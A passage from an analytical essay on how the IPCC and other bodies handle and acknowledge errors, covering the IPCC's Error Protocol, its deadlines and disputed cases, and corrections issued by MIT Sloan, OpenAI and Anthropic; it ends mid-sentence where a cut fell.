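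The IPCC's leaders looked into the claim and found the challenge "without foundations", according to a statement quoted in *IPCC mystery graph solved* (Pielke, 2010). The allegation stayed in print. The article had quoted Simon Lewis, a tropical forest scientist at the University of Leeds, as a critic of the IPCC's use of the WWF report. Lewis said the story gave a false impression. *Scientist Files Official Complaint Over ‘Distorted’ News Story on IPCC Errors* (Adam) reported that he complained to the Press Complaints Commission, then the British newspapers' regulator. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), he did so only after requests to the newspaper had failed.

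The *Sunday Times* printed a correction on 20 June, 140 days after the article, and removed the original from its website. It accepted that peer-reviewed evidence supported the IPCC's statement. According to the text reproduced by the Spanish news site Ecoticias, the WWF report omitted a reference by mistake, but its figure came from research by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute. Another complainant, Richard North, then argued that the correction was itself inaccurate, but the Press Complaints Commission did not uphold his complaint (*Dr Richard A E North v The Sunday Times*).

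So the allegation that the claim was bogus was a false alarm. The critics were right on a smaller point, that the IPCC had cited a campaign group's report for something it could have supported with research papers. PBL classes this as "unnecessary reliance on grey referencing", which it treats as grounds for a comment, not an erratum. The Working Group II errata replace faulty references in several other chapters but leave the Amazon sentence unchanged. The IPCC could have defended the sentence and added a better source in the same reply, which would have given the newspaper less to report.

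In the same statement, the leaders dismissed a complaint about disaster losses and wrote that there had been no error on either issue, which was too sweeping. The complaint concerned a graph that compared the cost of weather disasters with global temperature, and Pielke reported that one of the IPCC's contributing authors agreed with him that it was misleading. By December 2012 the errata included a new caption for the graph, because the old one had credited the temperature data to the wrong source, but the IPCC kept the graph itself. One letter can contain a false alarm, a sourcing error and a difference of judgement, so a single verdict on the whole letter will be wrong about part of it.

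### Nic Lewis and the climate sensitivity figure

In 2011 Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, wrote to the IPCC about a figure in its 2007 Working Group I volume. The figure compared several studies' probability curves for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Lewis wrote that the curve for one study, by Piers Forster and Jonathan Gregory, differed substantially from the published original. Climate Audit's *Nic Lewis on IPCC Climate Sensitivity* (2011) reported his charge that the IPCC had made very high warming look more probable than the study did.

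The dispute is about a prior, the weight that a statistician gives to each possible value before looking at the data. Forster and Gregory had estimated how much extra heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. Climate sensitivity is a constant divided by that heat loss, so giving equal weight to equal steps of heat loss gives a sensitivity of S degrees a weight proportional to 1/S². The IPCC used the same data but gave equal weight to equal steps of sensitivity, which multiplies the original probability curve by S². This makes a sensitivity of 6 degrees nine times as probable, relative to 2 degrees, as it was before.

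The IPCC had disclosed this. In the figure's caption, the IPCC (2007) stated that the results had been "transformed to a uniform prior distribution", and it warned in the chapter that uniform priors generally favour high sensitivity. julesandjames (2007), who had made the same objection earlier, quoted that warning in *IPCC AR4 comments* soon after publication. The IPCC knew about the problem and made a choice, so this is a difference of judgement, although a disclosure in statistical terms is of little use to most people who look at a graph.

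Gabriele Hegerl, one of the chapter's two coordinating lead authors, passed the letter on to be handled under the new protocol. The climate scientist Judith Curry wrote in *IPCC’s new protocol for addressing possible errors* that this was apparently the procedure's first test. Lewis objected that complainants could not comment on the IPCC's findings and that the IPCC would not publish its reasons. A reader of Curry's blog predicted that the IPCC would rule the complaint a mere disagreement.

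The IPCC does not appear to have published a ruling on Lewis's complaint. The IPCC's *Errata* (2012) for Working Group I, last updated in June of that year, has no entry for the figure. It does include a new caption for a related table, which lists the studies that used a uniform prior and names two exceptions. No reason is given for the change, so it is unclear whether Lewis's letter prompted it. If the IPCC decided that the complaint was a difference of opinion, it should have published a reply. Without one, Lewis could reasonably go on believing that he had found an error.

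The IPCC had taken its method from a 2005 paper by David Frame, Myles Allen and colleagues, and Lewis (2014) went on to argue in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* that this paper was faulty. This was a different kind of complaint, because anyone can repeat a calculation, and if the calculation was wrong, the IPCC had inherited an error. Frame, Allen and colleagues maintained that the paper's central conclusion still stood. In *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025), Lewis was having the same argument about a more recent study. Two scientists had described his objections as "differences in opinion on methodological choices and priors", and he insisted that he had identified errors.

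Complaints like his are easier to sort if both sides first agree on what would settle them. Comparing the IPCC's curve with the published one shows that they differ, but no comparison or recalculation can settle whether the uniform prior was a good choice.

### The UN panel's definition of AI

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the wording of the panel's definition of AI by comparing it with earlier ones. The panel's preliminary report describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience in the form of data (p. 11). In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people have "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate", but the UN panel left it out, along with any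 mention of objectives.

Salvaggio believes the omission will matter for policy, because governments use the UN's text as a reference and may come to see harm as something AI systems do without anyone being responsible. He also thinks calling data "experience" makes the systems sound human. He admits that the panel says on page 38 that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm, but he thinks this conflicts with much of the rest of the text.

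His comparison of the wordings is factual and, judging by the texts he quotes, accurate. His objection, however, is not a report of an error. A definition can be unhelpful or one-sided, but the panel did not get a fact wrong by choosing this one. It would have made an error if it had claimed to quote the OECD and then changed the words. The panel also did not start the trend, since the OECD had removed "human-defined" three years earlier. The charge that page 38 conflicts with page 11 comes closest to being checkable. PBL has a category for inconsistent messages and treats them as comments.

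The right remedy is a published reply explaining why the panel left out developers and objectives. An erratum would be wrong even if the panel came to agree with Salvaggio, because governments would take it to mean that the first definition was a factual error. The panel could change the wording in its comprehensive report in 2027 and explain why there. Salvaggio also suggests that Bengio's concern with extreme risks shaped the definition. An assessment body can't check a claim about motives against a source, so it would do well to answer only the criticism of the text.

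### How serious is the mistake?

Counts of errors in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report ranged from one to several dozen. In February 2010 RealClimate knew of one legitimate error, or at most two. After PBL's review that July, the IPCC (2010) referred to "a small number of minor errors". PBL had listed 35 errors or comments, of which IPCC authors accepted 12 as errata, according to the BBC's *Dutch review backs UN climate panel report*. By December 2012 the errata for Working Group II alone had 48 numbered entries, most of which matter only to someone checking the reference concerned.

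These counts are compatible because each used a different threshold for how serious a mistake had to be to count. A body can avoid this confusion by grading every confirmed problem for severity as well as class.

| Severity | What the mistake touches | Example from the 2007 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A reference, label or spelling, with no effect on any claim | Two references swapped in the Latin America chapter |
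| Medium | A claim in a chapter that no summary repeats and no policy uses | The anchovy projection |
| High | A summary, or a number that governments use | The African yields claim |

A problem's severity is independent of its class. An outdated finding in the summary can do more harm than an avoidable error in a footnote, even though the authors did nothing wrong. The body should use severity to decide how fast to act and whom to tell, and class to decide what to publish.

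Position in the report is only a rough guide to severity. A table deep in the Working Group I volume listed global warming potentials, the factors that governments use to convert other greenhouse gases into equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. The table accidentally omitted a number of gases, and the IPCC had to reprint the whole table. A country that relied on the original would have had no factor for those gases, yet grading by location alone would have put this error in the middle of the scale.

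An error in a prominent place can still be minor. The summary of the IPCC's Synthesis Report gave a range of 75 to 250 million Africans exposed to increased water stress by 2020. PBL calculated that the range should have been 90 to 220 million. The correct range fell within the published one, and PBL did not consider the difference significant. The IPCC's 2013 errata for the Synthesis Report did not correct it.

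A typing mistake can also be serious. In another Working Group I table, the IPCC had to change one study's estimate from 0.54 to −0.54 because the missing minus sign had turned a cooling influence on the climate into a warming one. The IPCC lets support staff handle typographical errors under the supervision of a Working Group's co-chairs. That makes sense for spelling, but somebody has to notice when a single character reverses a finding. For this reason, the IPCC requires a check for possible effects on the summaries whenever anyone alleges an error in a chapter.

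## How the IPCC's errata procedure works and how long it takes

The IPCC adopted a written procedure for alleged errors, the Error Protocol, in May 2011, 17 months after the BBC first reported the dispute over the glaciers. The co-chairs of Working Group II, whose volume contained the false date, prepared the first version. The IPCC's chair presented it to governments as a three-page draft in October 2010, and they told the IPCC's leaders to finish it. The protocol covers old reports as well as new ones. Governments have amended it once, in October 2013, to lengthen its deadlines.

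### Reporting an error

Anyone can report a suspected error to the IPCC. Its *Error Protocol* page asks for an e-mail with the person's name, telephone number, organisation and country, and the publication, chapter, page and line of the suspected error. This format works well for a wrong date but is more awkward for reporting that a summary leaves out an essential qualification, because an omission has no line number.

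The IPCC's draft procedure (2010) would have let far fewer people start the process. Only a co-chair of the report, a coordinating lead author of the chapter (one of the scientists who head its writing team) or a member of the current Bureau could have asked for an evaluation. An outsider such as Graham Cogley, who exposed the glacier error, would have had to persuade one of them to take up his complaint.

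Under the final protocol, the Secretariat, the IPCC's permanent office in Geneva, logs the claim in an internal tracking system and acknowledges it. It then forwards the claim to the current co-chairs of the Working Group concerned. The co-chairs and the group's bureau, the elected scientists who assist them, decide whether to act. They may first consult their predecessors or the chapter's authors. At this stage, the Secretariat tells the claimant and closes the case only if they all agree that the claim needs no action.

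The co-chairs have no deadline for this first decision and do not have to give written reasons. A claimant whose case ends at this stage gets no independent hearing and has no right of appeal.

The protocol solves one problem from 2010, when the IPCC blamed its slow response partly on author teams that had disbanded. The current co-chairs now handle every case, including those about reports they did not oversee. They must involve the original authors, and if a leading author is unavailable, they choose a qualified replacement.

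### When the authors agree

If the coordinating lead authors accept that there is an error, they and the co-chairs discuss whether the correction needs outside expertise. Usually the authors know enough to write the erratum themselves. The Working Group's bureau approves it, and the Secretariat posts it and informs the claimant. Typographical errors take fewer steps, since the group's support staff can correct them.

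For a harder correction, the co-chairs and the Bureau appoint a Review Team of at least two experts who did not help to draft the chapter and one author who did. The team has two months to propose wording for the correction. If the authors, the team and the Bureau cannot agree on it, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint an Independent Review Committee of at least three experts. None of them may have helped to draft the chapter or served as an author or Bureau member in either the old assessment or the current one.

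The glacier error would probably have followed the simplest of these routes, because the arithmetic was clear. But that route has no time limits. The authors could have taken a month or a year over their erratum without breaking the rules, and the bureau could have taken just as long to approve it.

### When the authors deny the error

Authors who reject a claim of error must briefly explain in writing why their text is right. The co-chairs then have two months to appoint an Initial Review Group of two Bureau members and either an author from the current assessment or, if none is available, an outside expert. The group has two months to decide whether it agrees with the authors.

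If the group finds no error, the authors have another two months to write a short document explaining why, although they already wrote one at the start. The bureau approves the document and the Secretariat closes the case. If the group finds an error, the bureau tries to agree on an erratum with the authors. If they cannot agree, the chair has two months to appoint an Independent Review Committee, which then has two months to explain why there is no error or, if there is one, propose what to do about it.

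The limits for a disputed sentence in a chapter add up as follows:

| How the dispute ends | Draft of October 2010 | Protocol of May 2011 | Protocol since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first review group sides with the authors | 2 + 2 + 2 weeks = 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 2 + 2 + 2 months = 6 months |
| The independent committee finds no error | 2 + 2 weeks + 1 month + 2 weeks = about 2½ months | about 2½ months | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 months = 8 months |
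| The independent committee finds an error | 2 + 2 weeks + 1 month + 1 month = about 3 months | about 3 months | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 months = 8 months |

The eight months therefore date from 2013. In the version it first adopted, the IPCC had kept the short limits of the draft.

A case can also take much longer than eight months without anybody missing a deadline, because some steps have no time limit and are left out of the table. These are the first decision on whether to act, the authors' first explanation, the bureau's attempt to reach agreement, and the writing and approval of the erratum.

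### Why the deadlines grew

The IPCC's chair explained the change in a paper for the October 2013 meeting of governments. By then, the IPCC (2013) had applied the protocol 26 times and judged that it was "working very well", except that the deadlines had been "very difficult to meet". It was hard to reach the people needed for a case and to arrange conference calls, and few experts wanted to sit on review groups. The chair argued that missing deadlines frequently was undesirable and that the IPCC should set more realistic ones. Governments agreed, and in its decision the IPCC (2013) replaced every limit with a uniform two months. The decision describes the deadlines as "indicative", so they are not binding.

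The reasons are believable. The scientists who do this work are volunteers, and a late review is better than one that meets a two-week deadline because the reviewers didn't read the evidence. But the uniform two-month limit is hard to justify. Finding three willing experts may well take that long, but authors who have already defended their sentence once do not need two months to defend it again in a short document. The time allowed for the most common kind of dispute, in which the first reviewers support the authors, went from six weeks to six months.

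The paper also contains no figures on how long the 26 cases took. Governments could not tell from it whether the IPCC typically missed its time limits by a few days or by several months, or which steps caused the delay. The tracking system records each step, so the IPCC could have worked this out.

### The authors' veto and the contested erratum

Before adopting the protocol, the IPCC lengthened the draft's deadlines and, more importantly, changed the procedure for errors found by an Independent Review Committee. Under the draft, the committee would have written the erratum itself and needed approval from the Working Group's bureau, its co-chairs and the IPCC's chair, but not from the chapter's authors.

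In the final protocol, the committee only proposes a course of action, and the authors must agree both that there is an error and how to handle it. If they still do not agree, the co-chairs and the chair issue a contested erratum. This notice, signed by the chair, reports the claimed error and explains that the IPCC cannot resolve the matter until it reassesses the subject in the present or next cycle. Readers could wait years for that reassessment.

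There is a good argument for giving authors this veto. Governments elect the Bureau and the co-chairs, and they accept chapters without editing them. If newly elected leaders could rewrite earlier chapters, a government that disliked a finding might try to get it "corrected" after an election. The veto makes this impossible. The draft also guarded against it, though, because leaders could have overruled the authors only after experts who had worked on neither assessment had found an error.

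The veto also allows authors to judge their own work. The Asia chapter's team told reviewers it had made revisions when it had not, and under the protocol the same people would have had a say on any erratum. Even after an independent committee finds a mistake, the IPCC doesn't have to mention that finding in the contested erratum. Publishing the committee's conclusion alongside the authors' dissent would have protected the authors just as well and told readers much more.

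The second change was to how the IPCC explains rejected claims. Under the draft, it would have posted on its website an explanation of why the text was not an error. Under the final protocol, the bureau approves the explanation and the Secretariat "informs the claimant". The IPCC may post a short explanatory statement with an erratum, but it has no duty to publish anything when it rejects a claim. Nic Lewis's objection about unpublished reasons therefore had a basis in the rules.

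### A second approval for summaries

Governments approve the summaries for policymakers, so the protocol also gives them the final decision on correcting those summaries. The former co-chairs and the relevant chapter authors write the erratum, the Working Group's current bureau approves it, and it then goes to the Panel. The process for errors in the Synthesis Report is similar but goes through the IPCC's main Bureau. Typographical errors are the only ones exempt from these procedures.

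If an error began in a chapter, the IPCC must correct the chapter first, then the summary, then the Synthesis Report, finishing each before starting the next. The deadlines for each correction add up to eight months if a dispute goes through every stage, so the deadlines for three fully disputed corrections total 24 months. Such a case is unlikely, because people who have conceded an error in a chapter would hardly deny it in the summary. But even when everyone agrees, the texts that most officials read are corrected last.

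### The Executive Committee

The InterAcademy Council had recommended creating an Executive Committee to approve minor corrections between the Panel's yearly meetings, because the Bureau met too seldom and had too few powers to do this. The Council wanted the committee to have ideally no more than twelve members, including three independent members with relevant experience, some of them from outside climate science. It argued that the independent members would make the committee more credible.

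The IPCC (2011) set up the committee without the independent members. The committee consists of the chair, the vice-chairs and the co-chairs, with the head of the Secretariat and the heads of the support units as advisers. Its membership has stayed roughly the same. The IPCC (2026) lists twelve members at the committee's December 2025 meeting: the chair, three vice-chairs, seven co-chairs and one member representing a region.

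These members normally decide by consensus. On particularly urgent matters, the chair may decide alone after considering the committee's opinion, and must report the decision to the Panel. The committee oversees the handling of errors, but it has less power to correct them than the Council wanted. It can approve an erratum for a summary only if the Panel delegates that step, and it may also postpone the question until the next session of the Bureau or the Panel. The co-chairs who run the cases also sit on the committee, so its oversight largely consists of the IPCC's leaders checking one another.

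Still, the committee has approved some corrections quickly. In a progress report, the IPCC (2015) described three errors found after governments had approved the summaries or the Synthesis Report of the Fifth Assessment. The committee approved the corrections in December 2014, January 2015 and February 2015, after telling the Panel about them. The IPCC's own leaders requested fast approval each time to avoid delaying the printing of the reports, but an outside claimant has no way to request it.

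### One word in the 2023 summary

In a more recent case, a claimant asked the IPCC to delete one word from the Synthesis Report summary that governments approved in March 2023. The summary stated that "actors in civil society, including businesses, youth, women, labour, media, Indigenous Peoples" and others influence support for climate policy. The claimant wrote that "including" was factually incorrect because Indigenous Peoples are not part of civil society.

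The chair, Jim Skea, decided after consulting colleagues that the claim warranted action and that the error was not typographical. The IPCC drew up an erratum in consultation with his predecessor and the former co-chairs, and the Bureau approved it. On 21 March 2024, the IPCC's Secretary wrote to all governments that the IPCC would make the change unless he heard objections by 5 April (Mokssit, 2024).

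Treating silence as consent reduced the governments' part to 15 days, whereas waiting for their next meeting could have taken months. The claim arrived after the approval session, so the earlier steps took at most about a year.

It is debatable whether this was an error under the IPCC's definition, because whether a group belongs to civil society depends on how one defines the term, and the protocol excludes new interpretations. As a side effect, the sentence without "including" no longer places businesses, women or the media within civil society either. Such a change alters what governments agreed to, which is a good reason to ask them first, even if it takes longer.

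### What happens out of sight

The public cannot follow a case while it is open. The tracking system is on a protected website where Executive Committee members log in. The IPCC does not have to announce that it has received a claim, mark the disputed passage or give an expected date for a decision. The claimant gets an acknowledgement with a general description of the next steps, and is told the result at the end. The 2013 paper reports that the IPCC had communicated with claimants in good time in every case.

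Committee minutes occasionally show that a review is still in progress. The minutes of the Executive Committee's January 2013 meeting, as posted by the IPCC (2018), mention a continuing review of a claim about the 2007 Working Group III volume. Someone who had just downloaded the volume would have had no reason to look through committee papers to find this.

Keeping open claims secret has some merit. A public list would lend the IPCC's authority to baseless allegations, and people who wanted to discredit a report could fill the list with complaints. The IPCC could avoid most of this by listing only the claims that its co-chairs had found worth pursuing.

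Most of what outsiders know about a contested case comes from the claimants. *The IPCC Sinks to a New Low* (Pielke, 2012) includes the IPCC's full reply to Pielke's complaint about disaster losses. He sent the IPCC four alleged errors in May 2012. The two coordinating lead authors dated their findings 23 August, and the reply reached him on 13 September, about four months after he wrote. The coordinating lead authors rejected two of the claims and offered a new caption for the graph in the third. They ruled that the protocol did not apply to the fourth, which concerned a January 2010 IPCC press statement defending the passage, because the statement was not part of a report.

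The authors' position is weakest in the first rejection. The chapter cited studies that had found no upward trend in hurricane losses, "but this was before the remarkable hurricane losses of 2004 and 2005". Pielke pointed to a paper, available before the deadline, which showed that those two years did not change the trend. The authors replied that the clause only described the order of events and did not suggest a different result. Most readers would take the "but" to suggest one. An independent reviewer might have noticed this, but the reply as Pielke reproduces it contains only the authors' own findings.

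The decision on the press statement also shows that no procedure exists for correcting what an assessment's leaders say about it, even though officials and journalists often learn about the assessment that way. The protocol would not have covered the IPCC's statement on the glaciers either.

### Where the corrections appear

In 2013 the IPCC's Executive Committee decided to leave the electronic version of record unmodified and put approved corrections in separate files. Readers could also download a "working version" with the same text, plus flags that contain or link to the corrections. Leaving the version of record unmodified preserves exactly what the authors wrote and governments accepted, which matters when someone quotes an old report. But anyone who opens only that version will read the mistake with no warning in the text. In February 2015 the IPCC still thought it needed to clarify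 how corrections should appear in printed, translated and electronic versions.

The protocol does not cover translations, because governments approve only the original text. In 2013 the committee agreed to develop a separate process for them that would end in a version endorsed by the official UN translators.

The IPCC corrects its meeting papers more simply than its reports. When a March 2026 paper misspelled a Bureau member's name, the IPCC (2026) reissued the whole document, marked it as a corrigendum and explained the change in a footnote on the cover, so readers could see at once what had changed. A thousand-page volume is harder to reissue, and its corrections would soon outgrow a footnote, but the same approach would be practical for a short summary.

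### The record since 2011

The IPCC keeps its errata on one public page, sorted by report. All six reports it lists for the sixth assessment cycle have errata. The lists for the three main volumes date from July, November and December 2022. The list for the second volume, on impacts, comes with seven replacement figures. The special reports on oceans and on land needed separate errata for the summaries in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, while the one on 1.5 °C of warming needed them only for the French summary.

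The IPCC also continues to correct old reports. It updated the errata for its 1995 assessment in 2012, and those for the 2014 volume on limiting climate change in March 2021. Most errata lists show only the date of their latest update, so readers cannot tell from them how long any one correction took.

Most of the corrections seem to be small. In its 2015 progress report, the IPCC described the "overwhelming majority" of the errors it had tracked since 2011 as typographical or technical. Claims also cluster around publication. The IPCC had 12 open in October 2014, when it was finishing the Fifth Assessment. By 6 February 2015 it had closed ten of them, received eight new ones and closed three of those, which left seven open. Closing 13 claims in a few months is respectable, although most were probably simple corrections. Some claims had taken longer than expected, which the report attributed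 to the complexity of the alleged error, the availability of experts and "the diligence in moving the process forward".

The number of error claims is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. By September 2013 the IPCC had applied the protocol fewer times across all its reports than there were entries in the errata for the 2007 impacts volume alone. One claim can produce several corrections, and some entries may be older than the protocol.

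No entry on the IPCC's errata page is labelled a contested erratum, which may mean that the IPCC's search for consensus works. However, the page doesn't list claims that the co-chairs dismiss at the first step or that a review group rejects. Without a count of these claims, nobody outside the IPCC can tell whether authors rarely dispute real errors or whether disputed claims rarely get far enough to need a contested erratum.

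The IPCC began a review of its principles and procedures in 2026, but the handling of errors was not among the twelve topics its Bureau chose for discussion. Those topics included conflicts of interest and the use of artificial intelligence in preparing reports. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* reported that in March governments postponed the whole review to future sessions.

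## Acknowledging an error: how soon, in what words and by whom

The IPCC can take eight months or more to settle a disputed claim, and its error protocol does not cover what to tell the public in the meantime. An assessment body can announce within hours that someone has questioned a statement and that it is checking. It has to finish checking before it can admit that the statement was wrong and give the right one. The IPCC's leaders did not separate these steps in January 2010. Their statement neither admitted that the glacier date was false nor told readers that anyone was still checking it.

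### The holding statement

A holding statement is a short public message in which a body confirms that it has received a claim and is checking it. The body issues it before it knows the result. Two days after the BBC first reported the glacier dispute, the IPCC could have written:

> Glaciologists have questioned the statement on page 493 of our 2007 report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Two specialists who did not work on the chapter are checking it. We will publish their findings by 21 December, whether or not there is an error.

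With this message, the IPCC would have committed itself to a date and to publishing its answer even if the critics turned out to be mistaken, without yet conceding or defending anything. That goes further than its present protocol, which requires it to tell only the claimant when it rejects a claim, but a body that has publicly said a sentence is in doubt should also publish the outcome.

An organisation's leaders also have to avoid giving opinions until the check is over. Pachauri's promise of a position within two or three days was in effect a holding statement, but the next day he and a vice-chair undercut it by making conflicting comments to reporters.

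Scientific journals have a similar device, the expression of concern, which editors attach to a paper when they doubt its reliability. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, a page of news on withdrawn and disputed research, describes one that *Science* issued in 2026. The paper's authors had reported that talking to an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 per cent on average. They later found inconsistencies in their data, but say that a reanalysis supports the findings. The expression of concern let the editors warn readers without retracting a result that may be sound.

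A holding statement is worth issuing when checking the claimed error will take more than a day or two and either the claim is already in the press or officials are about to use the disputed number. If someone can check the claim in an afternoon, the body should publish the result instead. If the claim came by private e-mail and concerns a footnote, a reply to the sender is enough, and a public notice would only draw attention to an allegation that may be baseless.

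If a first look suggests that the critics are right, the body should add a warning not to rely on the disputed sentence. Otherwise it should leave the warning out. A first look would have justified a warning about the glaciers, because two sentences in the paragraph contradicted each other. In the Amazon rainforest affair, a warning would have steered readers away from a correct finding because a newspaper had got it wrong.

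### MIT's notice about its ransomware paper

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, said that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. The authors, two of whom worked for the security company Safe Security, had counted 2,811 attacks and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83 per cent) to "AI-enabled Threat Actors".

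That total equals the sum of all attacks by the eight gangs in the paper's table. The authors counted every attack by a gang they had labelled an AI user, whether or not the attack involved AI. LockBit accounted for 815 of these attacks. Without LockBit the share falls to 52 per cent, so the headline figure depended heavily on how one gang was labelled.

Security experts ridiculed the paper later that year, and MIT Sloan withdrew it. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the school replaced it with a note that the paper was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The note looks like a holding statement, but not a useful one, because readers could not tell from it which finding was in doubt, whether anyone had found an error, or when the school would decide.

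Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* recounts that the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Michael Siegel, the lead author, said that a revised version was coming and that the aim had been to draw attention to the growing use of AI in cyberattacks. Like Pachauri's remark about the "heightened awareness" of the glaciers, this may make readers suspect that the number mattered less than the alarm it caused.

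### The case for speed

If an institution does not explain its mistake, other people will. MIT Sloan did not say what was wrong with the ransomware paper, so the public account came from the paper's critics. TechRadar put one critic's phrase, "absolutely ridiculous", in its headline. People also look for a motive when an institution says little. Techzine reported that observers saw a possible conflict of interest, because two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration. Explaining the counting method would have let readers judge whether an ordinary mistake could account for the figure, though it would not have removed the conflict.

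OpenAI was much quicker in October 2026. On 6 October it released 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI announced that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. It attached a notice explaining "the gap" to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others.

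Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, still criticised OpenAI for not announcing the verified manuscripts first, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. But the press described the mistake in OpenAI's terms, including the sign error and the dependent papers. OpenAI had also prepared for corrections by publishing the results "with protocols for paper revisions and citations", according to its statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. An assessment body could publish such protocols on the day it launches a report.

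The strongest reason to acknowledge an error quickly is that people act on wrong findings. An analysis of 51 earlier studies, published in a Springer Nature journal in May 2025, concluded that ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. Commentators called it some of the best evidence so far. The publisher retracted it on 22 April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Schools and ministries could have cited it for almost a year. A correction procedure can do little about the time it takes someone to notice a problem, but a body controls the time between the first credible complaint and its first public statement.

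The UN panel may have very little time to acknowledge an error, since governments met to discuss its preliminary report only five days after its release. If someone had found a serious error on the first day, even a fast erratum might have come too late for the delegates, but a holding statement could have reached them.

### The case for waiting

A hasty correction can itself be wrong, as an IPCC erratum would have been if it had used the date of 2350 given in the press. OpenAI quickly withdrew some manuscripts, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report that it also corrected others for faults that had invalidated their conclusions. Only about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

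OpenAI had not presented the three withdrawals as a final count, though. Dan Roberts, who leads research there, wrote that it would keep adding corrections as it found them, according to Infobae. An organization can correct one sentence quickly without vouching for the rest if it says clearly what it has and hasn't checked.

Another danger is conceding too much. In July 2026 someone anonymously accused Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå University in Sweden, of including invented references in a book. She denied this and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". The university passed the case to the national board for research misconduct, which dismissed it, Retraction Watch reports. If the university had apologised for her in July, it would have confirmed a charge that the board did not uphold. Critics of an assessment often allege both a mistake and bad faith in the same letter.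 The body that published it can confirm a wrong reference at once, but an allegation of misconduct needs an inquiry.

OpenAI used a short wait well in an earlier case. On 14 February 2026 it published its model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a test of whether AI can produce correct research-level proofs. Over the next six days the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proofs. OpenAI then wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct, but "we now believe it is incorrect". It listed five attempts that it still thought had a high chance of being correct and left several others under review.

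The IPCC has a further reason to wait when the error is in a summary for policymakers, because delegates who bargained over a sentence might well object if they learnt from a press release that it was false. But their consent is needed only for the replacement wording, since whether the old figure is wrong is a matter of fact. The error protocol does not cover press statements, so the IPCC's chair could announce the error before governments agree on an erratum, provided he makes clear that the new wording still needs their approval. The two AI bodies do not face this difficulty.

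The reasons for waiting therefore mostly justify delaying the admission, and a body can issue a holding statement in the meantime. If the error is obvious from the start, the body should admit it without a holding statement, because announcing a two-week check of something it already knows is wrong is stalling.

### What a candid acknowledgement contains

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, corrected an error within a day. It had reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers, who it believed were working for the Chinese state, had used its coding tool against about thirty organisations. A note at the foot of the report, dated 14 November, corrects the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The first version overstated the rate by a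 factor of at least several hundred.

The note showed anyone who had quoted the first version exactly what to change, which is more than the IPCC's leaders offered in 2010. But Anthropic did not explain how the mistake happened or what followed from it. The corrected sentence still ends with the claim that human hackers could not have matched this speed. That is true of people typing, but human hackers routinely use scanning software that sends several requests a second or more. The speed itself would have been remarkable at thousands of requests per second, but at a few per second the remarkable thing is that an AI system was choosing them. In two more sentences, Anthropic could have said whether the comparison still held and whether the full report contained the same mistake.

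A complete acknowledgement has six parts, and none of these four cases has all of them.

| Part | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 | MIT Sloan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false statement | Word for word | Problem 2 "likely correct" | A notice on each manuscript | Missing |
| The right statement | Word for word | "Incorrect" | None, manuscripts withdrawn | Missing |
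| How it happened | Missing | Missing | A sign error | Missing |
| Which conclusions change and which do not | Missing | Five attempts probably stand, others under review | Two dependent manuscripts also fall | Missing |
| Who found it | Missing | The organisers and other mathematicians | Disputed | Unnamed reviewers |
| What happens next | Missing | Continued review | Further corrections | A revision, without a date |

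"How it happened" should cover both the slip and the failure to catch it. A sign error explains why the proof failed but not why OpenAI released it. Part of the reason is that about half of the results went out without full verification, which Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says a company representative told Retraction Watch. Sometimes a body cannot give the whole story. When MIT acted against a discredited preprint on AI and scientific discovery by a former doctoral student, it kept its inquiry confidential. But MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* did explain that the university acted because the paper was prominent and because it wanted to limit the effects of misconduct. This contrasts sharply with the note on the ransomware paper, which came from the same university in the same year.

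OpenAI explained well which conclusions were affected in the three withdrawn manuscripts, tracing the error through the two that depended on it. It was less helpful about the 14 revisions, because its announcement listed repaired proofs and corrected statements in the same sentence as an obsolete citation. Mathematicians who had relied on a revised manuscript could not tell from this whether its main result had changed. OpenAI could have told them by grading each correction for severity.

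Accounts also differ on who found the sign error. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI said it had discovered the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reported that the withdrawals came after experts had detected a significant error. Both could be true if outsiders wrote in during the audit. OpenAI could settle this by publishing when it first heard of the error and from whom. Crediting people who report errors also gives them a reason to report the next one.

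With what it knew in January 2010, the IPCC could have written an acknowledgement with all six parts:

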